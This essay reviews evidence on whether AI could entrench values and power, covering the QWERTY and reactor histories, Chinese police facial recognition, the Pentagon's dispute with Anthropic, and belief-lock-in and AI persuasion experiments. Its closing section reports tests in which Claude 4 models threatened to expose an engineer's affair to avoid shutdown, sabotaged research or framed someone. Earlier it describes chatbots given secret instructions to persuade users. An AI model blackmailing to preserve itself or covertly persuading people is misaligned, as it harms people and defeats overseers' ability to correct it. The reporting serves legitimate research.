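Most of the other attempts MacAskill describes had no lasting success. Mary I burned Protestants in England, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Pol Pot's government abolished religion in Cambodia, but Vietnam's army overthrew him in 1979, and Buddhism returned. Foreign armies stopped some of the worst attempts. These cases support MacAskill's claim that people with power often try to make their values permanent, but they provide much less evidence that such attempts work.

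### The keyboard and the reactor

Technical standards can last without an army or a church to defend them, so they may be a better test of whether options close by themselves. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that historical accident had fixed it in place. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival layouts soon appeared. Typists then developed touch typing on the Remington, which happened to have a QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had.

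David compares this process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. After each draw, you put the ball back and add another of the same colour. If you start with one red and one blue ball and draw red first, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. In a stronger version, where popularity brings ever greater advantages, one colour eventually takes over almost completely, but nobody can predict which. By 1905 the main makers of rival typewriters were also offering QWERTY, because they could change their keyboards cheaply and typists could not easily learn a new layout.

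David thought the industry had settled on the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to a layout designed by August Dvorak soon typed so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. According to their account of the Navy report in *Reason*'s *Typing Errors* (1996), the typists who switched to Dvorak's layout improved by 75 per cent, while a group given further training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the report measured the QWERTY group's speeds differently, which reduced that group's apparent gain by at least nearly half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard, and another researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

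QWERTY may not have been an accident. On early typewriters, the metal arms carrying the letters tended to jam if two neighbouring arms moved in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted how often this could have happened to someone typing out *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. A risky pair of letters would have come up about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout, and once every 14 with an alphabetical layout. Kay concludes that QWERTY would have beaten Dvorak's layout every time.

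Kay nevertheless thinks the forces David described were real. Around 1900, manufacturers introduced typewriters with a different arrangement of arms, on which QWERTY no longer prevented jams. They kept QWERTY because typists already knew it, and jams remained a problem for decades. QWERTY therefore outlasted the good reason for choosing it, which shows that a sensible early choice can last too long, just as an accidental one can.

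In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy. They disagreed largely about whether governments should correct markets. For political lock-in, it matters more that a keyboard's performance is easy to measure and that buyers can choose for themselves. Kay warns that these conditions may not hold for constitutions, so even a complete defence of QWERTY would not show that bad political arrangements correct themselves.

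The choice of nuclear reactor design is a better test of the effect of speed. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The United States instead adapted a naval reactor cooled by ordinary, or "light", water. This was the fastest way to build a civilian plant while it was competing with the Soviet Union, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*

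Electricity companies then bought reactors faster than they could learn about them. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the time the first full-scale light-water plants began operating in the late 1960s, American companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity, equivalent to about 70 large reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse had sold some early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, and the low prices encouraged buyers to underestimate what later plants would cost. The government had paid for smaller trial plants, as the economists' models of staged release would recommend, but companies did not wait to see how the full-sized versions performed.

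A slower pace might not have led to a different reactor design. Gillespie and colleagues say light water won because it was the most economical and reliable type in the government's experiments and trial plants. But the navy had already put years of work into light water, so these tests couldn't show how well other designs would have done with equal investment. The tests do suggest that light water was at least a reasonable choice.

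Light-water reactors have been dominant for about sixty years, though their dominance may be weakening. In 2026 the US nuclear regulator issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). It also approved a new small light-water reactor in Tennessee (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). Commitments made before the evidence supported them helped entrench light water, but they did not prevent a later return to another technology.

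### Does past upheaval predict future upheaval?

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that even if nearly every past arrangement has eventually given way, this doesn't show that future ones will too. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. He thinks history could settle too, because new technology would let people control what happens after them and because the inventions that upset their plans would eventually run out.

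The roulette comparison shows that a long period of upheaval can end in stability, but it is not evidence that society's upheavals will. People know that a roulette ball will settle because they understand friction and have seen it happen many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation settle. Society might be more like the weather, which has been changeable for billions of years because the Sun keeps supplying it with energy. MacAskill's reply defeats the simple argument that upheaval will continue because it has so far, but the case for lock-in still depends on predicting that AI will remove the main causes of change.

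Technological maturity is the most speculative part of the forecast. Nobody knows how many important inventions remain, or how close AI could bring society to the last of them. The end of invention also wouldn't rule out upheaval, because ideas can cause it too. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire without any new machine, and a new religion or moral argument could still unsettle a society that had nothing left to invent.

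Some historical evidence supports the view that stability increases when a cause of change disappears. Finnveden and colleagues cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was largely isolated, then began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan's rulers could give up a useful weapon as long as no foreign rival threatened them with it. This is a single case and concerns only one of the four causes, but it is better evidence than the roulette wheel because it involves an actual society that changed when outside pressure returned.

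If technological maturity is possible, faster progress could put rulers at greater risk each year and still make them more likely to last. Suppose a ruling group faces 100 major inventions before maturity, and each gives the group's opponents a 2 per cent chance of removing it. The group has a 13 per cent chance of surviving them all, whether they arrive over 200 years or ten. But over 200 years it would also have to pass power to a new generation about eight times. If each handover carried a 10 per cent risk of ending the group's rule, its overall chance of survival would fall below 6 per cent. Over ten years, the same people could stay in charge throughout, which would keep the chance at 13 per cent.

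This calculation assumes that inventions are no more dangerous to rulers when they arrive close together. If the faster pace doubled the risk from each invention to 4 per cent, the group's chance of surviving the ten years would fall below 2 per cent, and the objection that speed unsettles power would be right. No historical case shows which effect would be larger, because no society has gone through a century of invention in a decade.

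Every past regime has relied on enforcers who aged and could change sides. The Ottoman sultans tried to secure loyalty by taking Christian boys from their families and training them as soldiers, called Janissaries, who were supposed to be loyal only to the sultan. In 1622 the Janissaries overthrew Sultan Osman II, who was then murdered. Their revolt suggests that training alone may not produce obedience, but the sultans could not inspect a soldier's thoughts or replace him with an earlier copy of himself. If people learn to do both with AI, the fall of earlier regimes will be a poor guide to how long a future one could last.

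## Observed uses of AI to hold power

Some governments already use AI to watch and control their citizens, which provides current evidence alongside the historical cases of sultans and popes. This evidence covers only a few years and tools far weaker than AGI, so it can show entrenchment at most. It can also help test step 1 of the argument, that the same AI capabilities bring economic benefits and tighten political control.

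The most careful measurement comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local unrest led police to buy more facial recognition software, whether the software then reduced unrest, and how the police contracts affected the companies that won them.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

The four economists found 9,267 cases of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports around the world. These included protests, demands for policy changes, and threats such as boycotts. The economists also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies, mainly police, and facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Chinese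 companies must register new software with a ministry, so the economists could also count each company's products.

China's government censors the news, which could distort the count of protests. Beraja and colleagues say the censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the counts closely match those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative level below a province, was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

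A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for AI, so the economists adjusted for local income, population and government revenue. They also used weather to predict unrest, because it affects whether people turn out to protest and officials can't control it. An algorithm chose the best predictors from combinations of 18 weather measurements, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted in this way also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

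### Did facial recognition reduce unrest?

Comparing protest in places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly different places reacted to the same weather. Leaving out the adjustments for place, date and local income, their first estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.008 × AI − 0.23 × (weather × AI)

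Here "weather" is how favourable the weather was for unrest, and "AI" is how much facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average.

In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 incidents in a quarter. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 incidents. This additional facial recognition therefore reduces the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction is more than half where police have bought large amounts of both facial recognition and cameras, but cameras alone make no detectable difference.

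The economists ran a placebo test to check whether prefectures that buy AI have less unrest simply because they are better governed. If so, AI bought by agencies such as public hospitals and schools should have the same apparent effect as AI bought by the police. They found an effect less than a fifth as large, which they could not distinguish from zero. Past unrest and local leaders' prospects of promotion didn't explain the result either. But only the weather in the comparison is close to random. Police who buy facial recognition may also recruit more informers or monitor more phones, and the data would not show it.

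The size of the effect is also uncertain. With all the economists' adjustments, the best estimate is a 28 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 54 per cent. Unrest is very unevenly spread. Prefectures averaged 2.4 incidents a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few places may account for much of the result.

The middle term of the equation suggests a further limit, because one standard deviation more AI lowers unrest by only 0.008 standard deviations when the weather is average. Facial recognition seems to have damped surges of protest without much reducing the ordinary level. This estimate may understate its effect, since police bought the most facial recognition where they expected trouble, and the weather comparison can't correct for that.

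### Benefit and control from the same purchase

The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency soon after unrest in its area. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though only about 1 per cent of those with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021.

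Data may be part of the reason. A company that works for the police can train its software on huge numbers of faces and use what it learns in products for other customers. The contracts also fund research.

Winning any government contract might help a company, so the economists compared companies that won police contracts with companies that won contracts from other agencies in equally restive places. The police contracts led to about ten more products than the others. When the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to four products, which could be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment removes too much, because a large contract is one way police demand helps a company. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the difference remained statistically significant even with the adjustment.

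They found no sign that other facial recognition companies lost out. They could not check whether engineers and investment had moved away from other fields, such as medical AI.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring step 1 in practice. The same purchases made unrest less likely and led to more commercial products, so a government that wanted the products without the added control would have had to give some of that control up. In this industry, autocracy and innovation seem to have helped each other, although economists have often expected innovation to weaken autocrats or autocrats to stifle innovation.

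However, the study measures the two halves of this cycle separately. It doesn't show that the extra software then made policing more effective, which would make the cycle strengthen itself. The number of products is also a crude measure of benefit, since a minor shop-camera program counts as much as a major advance.

The need for human cooperation has limited rulers in the past. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new staff worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small step towards the automated security forces that Davidson and colleagues worry about in their work on AI-enabled coups. But people still ran the system, and desk officers can also refuse orders.

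### What the Chinese evidence leaves open

The study covers one technology in one country over seven years, and most local protests don't threaten the national government. The Communist Party had already ruled China for 65 years when the data begin, so facial recognition can't explain how it became secure. Beraja and colleagues say they don't believe China's stability comes mainly from AI, though they add the word "yet". They also don't think the cycle between AI and autocracy is inevitable, because entrepreneurs may invest less if the state can seize their property.

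The economists also didn't test whether each purchase suppressed more unrest as facial recognition software got better, though it improved enormously between 2014 and 2020. If later purchases suppressed more, that would support the claim that faster progress strengthens rulers.

Later events show that surveillance has limits. In November 2022, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some called for the country's leader to resign. The government dropped most restrictions within weeks. Police traced and detained many protesters afterwards, and the Communist Party stayed in power. AI may have helped to punish the protesters, but it did not prevent the protests or keep the policy in place.

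### Surveillance and opposition in other countries

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a working paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The imports also tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of political institutions. This correlation does not show that the imports caused the decline, because a government that fears for its survival may buy surveillance systems and weaken the courts at the same time.

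Individual cases show governments using AI against dissent, but they can't show how much difference it makes. In 2019 a man carried a cardboard figure of a detained activist through the Moscow metro. Police identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a week later. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that the police had used facial recognition and had violated his rights by doing so. By then Russia no longer complied with the court's judgments.

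In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Iran was using drones, facial recognition and a reporting app to enforce its dress code for women. Many Iranian women still went out with their hair uncovered, and the government had put a stricter dress law on hold a few months earlier. Identifying people who break a rule isn't enough to enforce it if there are too many of them to punish, or if punishing them might provoke a revolt. Cheaper AI would make it easier to punish large numbers of people but wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk of revolt.

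AI has also helped opponents of governments. In December 2023, the party of Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, Imran Khan, used a computer-generated copy of his voice to deliver a campaign speech. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that reporters did not have to show their faces. Beraja and colleagues also cite research from many countries in which the internet and social media strengthened protest movements and populist parties.

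These tools helped people speak, but did not help them remove anyone from office. Candidates backed by Khan's party won more seats than any other group in Pakistan's 2024 election, yet rival parties formed the government and Khan stayed in prison. Nicolás Maduro remained president after Venezuela's election, until an American military operation captured him in January 2026.

Whom a technology helps depends partly on who has access to it, as it did with the printing press. Anyone with a laptop can copy a voice, and more persuasive AI may help oppositions as well as governments. Searching a whole city for a face takes thousands of cameras and a database of identity photographs, which usually only a state has. The police can also arrest the person they find. General AI models could help either governments or their opponents, since many people can use them but only a few companies can build the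 best ones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Those companies could in principle limit what governments do with AI, much as soldiers and officials can limit a government by refusing orders. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over an attempt to set such limits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law did not account for how much AI would add to the government's surveillance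 powers.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

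Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

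The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second, broader law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they reasoned that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves by training each new version, and that this can count as a security risk under the law even if the company means well. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that the next supplier would face the same threat.

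On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The dispute shows how weak a supplier's refusal can be as a safeguard. The two restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The dispute does not show a government using AI to stay in power. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and neither court found that it planned to spy on Americans on a large scale.

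Competition further weakened the refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies so that no single company can corrupt the whole force. But a government with several suppliers can also choose the one that sets the fewest limits. To prevent both dangers, the suppliers would all have to keep the same basic restrictions, or the law would have to impose them.

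The government also has a strong democratic argument. The appeals court majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. If armies come to depend on AI, a company that could veto military operations would itself hold dangerous power. A law against mass surveillance would avoid this problem, because elected representatives would set the limit and courts would enforce it.

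Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon is already running, so the Pentagon could ignore the company's later wishes if it were content with an old model. But the appeals court in their dispute said that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Because AI is improving quickly, the government keeps needing new versions, which gives suppliers some influence over it. In this respect, rapid progress might limit a ruler's power, at least until the ruler can build the models without outside help.

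In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A court, Congress or a later administration could still reverse the exclusion. But if a similar decision gave one group control of much more powerful AI, six months might be long enough for that group to become too powerful for the courts to restrain.

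### Who controls Anthropic

Control over AI companies can also become entrenched. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, gives ordinary shareholders almost no say. Under the arrangement described in Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

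The founders' power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so each can give away 80 per cent of their equity, as they have pledged to do, without losing the vote. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

This is an explicit arrangement, so it isn't de facto lock-in, and it governs a company instead of a country. It has clear advantages for anyone who wants AI companies to put safety ahead of profit. If shareholders who wanted the Pentagon's business had pressed Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, the founders could have overruled them, but the founders could also overrule shareholders who were right.

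Whether such control is temporary in any useful sense depends on how fast AI develops. In a slow transition, founders who stay for thirty years would be in charge for only part of it, and other companies, courts and legislatures would have many chances to respond. If AI transformed the economy and the balance of military power within five years, those founders would still be in charge when the most important decisions came up, and the condition that ends their control might be met only after those decisions had taken effect.

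## Experiments on fixing beliefs in people and values in AI

Surveillance and special voting shares protect people in power from others who want to remove them. Their position would be much more secure if AI left nobody wanting a change, or if the AI systems enforcing an arrangement had values that never changed. Researchers have begun to test how firmly AI can fix people's beliefs and how firmly training can fix an AI's values.

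### Evidence counted twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that might narrow people's beliefs even if nobody sets out to persuade anyone. Developers train language models on what people write, people adopt some beliefs from the models' output, and developers train new models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues expect this loop to lead a population to false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. They call this outcome lock-in, though a shared false belief would narrow the world's future only if something important depended on it.

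The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman suspects that a local well is making people ill and tells a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on messages like hers, and that version tells her that many people suspect the well. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects her own suspicion. The version after that learns from her increased confidence.

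The mathematical version has *N* agents, made up of one language model and *N* − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps taking new, slightly inaccurate measurements and combines them with the model's latest estimate. The model in turn combines the estimates of all the users. λ1 is the weight that the model gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ2 is the weight that each user gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The group never settles on the truth if

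(*N* − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

This happens because the model's confidence returns to it through its users. For each unit of confidence the model has, each user adopts λ2 and reports that back, and the model adopts λ1 of each of the *N* − 1 reports, so (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 units return. If each unit returns as 1.1, the original unit grows to about 117 after 50 round trips. If it returns as 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.005. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so when (*N* − 1)λ1λ2 is greater than 1, errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything the group learns later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group finds the truth when it is 1 or less.

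The condition looks easy to meet. With 100 users and one model, the product is 1 when both weights are 0.1, so any higher mutual trust is enough. With 100 million users, both weights would only need to be slightly above one in 10,000.

But the weights are unlikely to stay the same as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each member of a large group less, and that a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the model averaged its users, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users would cancel out and the product would equal λ2. Users would then have to trust the model more than they trust themselves before anything went wrong. Some people may trust it that much on medical or legal questions, but this condition is much harder to meet than a mutual trust of 0.1.

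The theorem also leaves out forces that pull beliefs back towards the truth. People check facts, and models learn some things from sources other than human opinion, such as mathematical problems whose answers a computer can verify. Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how these forces interact with the loop. Moral beliefs are a harder case because no measurement can correct them.

### Simulated people and real conversations

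Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an expert authority, which read all the opinions and gave the people a summary. After reading it, the simulated people revised their opinions, trusting the authority as much as their instructions told them to.

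The four topics included whether population decline will benefit young people and how history should judge the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg for not retiring. Another model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9.

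This shows that the loop can work in a group of language models told to defer to an authority. The simulated people received no new evidence about the topic, so nothing could have moderated their views. They may also be poor stand-ins for real people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the opinions of 391 people in Britain changed after they read Reddit comments. Six language models, each given a description of the person it was imitating, failed to reproduce the changes. The models shifted their opinions more often than people did, though by smaller amounts, and couldn't tell which comments people would find convincing. They also chose neutral positions too often, so this bias doesn't explain why the simulated groups went to extremes.

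Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They then measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main test used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

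If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. Results for the first prediction were mixed. Diversity on moral, political and religious matters fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three updates for which there were data, though at the last of these, four of the six measures of diversity showed no statistically significant change.

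A different mix of users after each update could produce the same pattern, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually. All six tests pointed to lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance, with a 7 per cent probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large.

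A bigger problem is that the tests measure what people write about, which may have little to do with what they believe. If a new version is better at drafting essays on religion, more people will ask it for them, and diversity will fall without anyone changing their mind. A million people who all discuss abortion may disagree completely about it. The tests also rely on the assumption that OpenAI trained each new version on what recent users wrote. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

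Later work has examined parts of the loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies groups of only language models, in which recommendations based on the group's earlier choices influence its later ones. It also reviews research on groups that include both people and AI. In one experiment, stories became more alike when only AI systems revised them, while mixed groups kept a better balance of creativity and variety. Another found preliminary signs that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups. People may therefore weaken the loop by adding their own ideas, at least while enough of them take part.

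Tracking where a claim came from might also weaken the effect. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests such a method in a simulation where simulated people pass on reports from an AI. The more confident the AI is, the more they repeat the report. The method cut the number of repetitions by 18 per cent with one language model and 14 per cent with another, though each run had only three rounds of feedback.

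Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of the whole loop with real people. Such a trial would have to vary what a chatbot tells its users, retrain it on their replies, and repeat this several times. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run one, since they control the chatbots and hold the data. A comparison group may also be getting harder to find. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether there is still a human baseline that AI hasn't influenced, and calls the loop's long-run effects on behaviour "genuinely unknown".

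### How far AI can change minds

Randomised trials have tested one part of the loop, the influence of AI on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In its main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how much further agreement moved after these discussions than after a non-political chat with an AI.

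| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours beforehand and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

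The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

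In a separate experiment, AI also changed how much money people gave away. Participants could donate any part of a £1 payment to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

The researchers in these experiments paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject, which someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday hasn't agreed to do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever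 the subject came up naturally. The other users had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a covert effect, about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

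This is partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about basic income, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered one. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The arguments may also have been weak because they were brief. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

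Users in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it after the study. A company with competitors would therefore risk losing customers if it tried harder to persuade them. A government that allowed only one chatbot would not face that risk, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case. The experiment also tested only changes to the chatbot's instructions, although training a model to persuade can make it more effective.

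### Whether changed opinions last

The evidence so far suggests that most of the effect of a single conversation fades, so a shift of 21 points may matter much less than it would if it were permanent. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

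Repeated conversations might add up, but on these figures they would have to be frequent. If each conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points and 15 per cent of the effect survives until the next one, ten months later, the shift levels off at about 15 points just after a conversation and about 2 points just before the next. Daily conversations could do far more if people kept listening, but Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week in the covert experiment and found no sign that the effect was growing.

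They found more persistence in a side test. Before the main experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either praised social media or gave a balanced view. About 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. Three weeks is longer than a news story usually holds attention, but the test doesn't show how much would remain after a year.

The lock-in hypothesis depends on AI making people more confident in what they already think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on a direct test of this, in which an AI was told to either strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration through conversation. The AI weakened people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could strengthen it. If that holds more widely, chatbots are better at weakening opinions than strengthening them,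 which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. However, people who are already confident may have little room to become more so, and a few exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot are a weak test of how years with a trusted assistant would affect someone's views.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots that keep drifting towards each user's opinions could create personal echo chambers. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, a chatbot that learns from only one user has *N* − 1 equal to 1, so the product of the two weights alone has to exceed 1, and at least one side would have to give the other more weight than it gives itself. Such echo chambers would also leave people disagreeing with one another, perhaps more than before, which could make politics worse but wouldn't bring a whole society to one view.

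A change in opinion can have lasting effects even if it only lasts until polling day. Velez and colleagues point out that even a shift as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, and the winner could then use the office to entrench a hold on power. The chance to shift opinions secretly in this way seems limited at present, because political conversations with chatbots are uncommon. In an analysis by Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, about 6 per cent of Americans' conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting.

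None of these experiments found that AI can make adults' beliefs permanent. Anyone who wanted to maintain the shifts that faded would have to keep renewing them, and so keep control of the chatbots people use. Persuasion could therefore help entrench a ruler, but it could make their rule permanent only if the AI systems stayed loyal. Children who grow up relying on AI for answers might respond differently, but no trial has yet followed them.

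### Training values into AI

MacAskill assumes that training can instil values that hold in unforeseen situations, both in his example of a constitution enforced by AGI and in his worry about minds whose makers choose their preferences. Current training sometimes achieves this on a small scale. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic.

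The researchers started from a known fault in the Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model working for a company learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that the engineer was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In the other two tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over the three tests.

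Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI did nothing wrong reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1 per cent.

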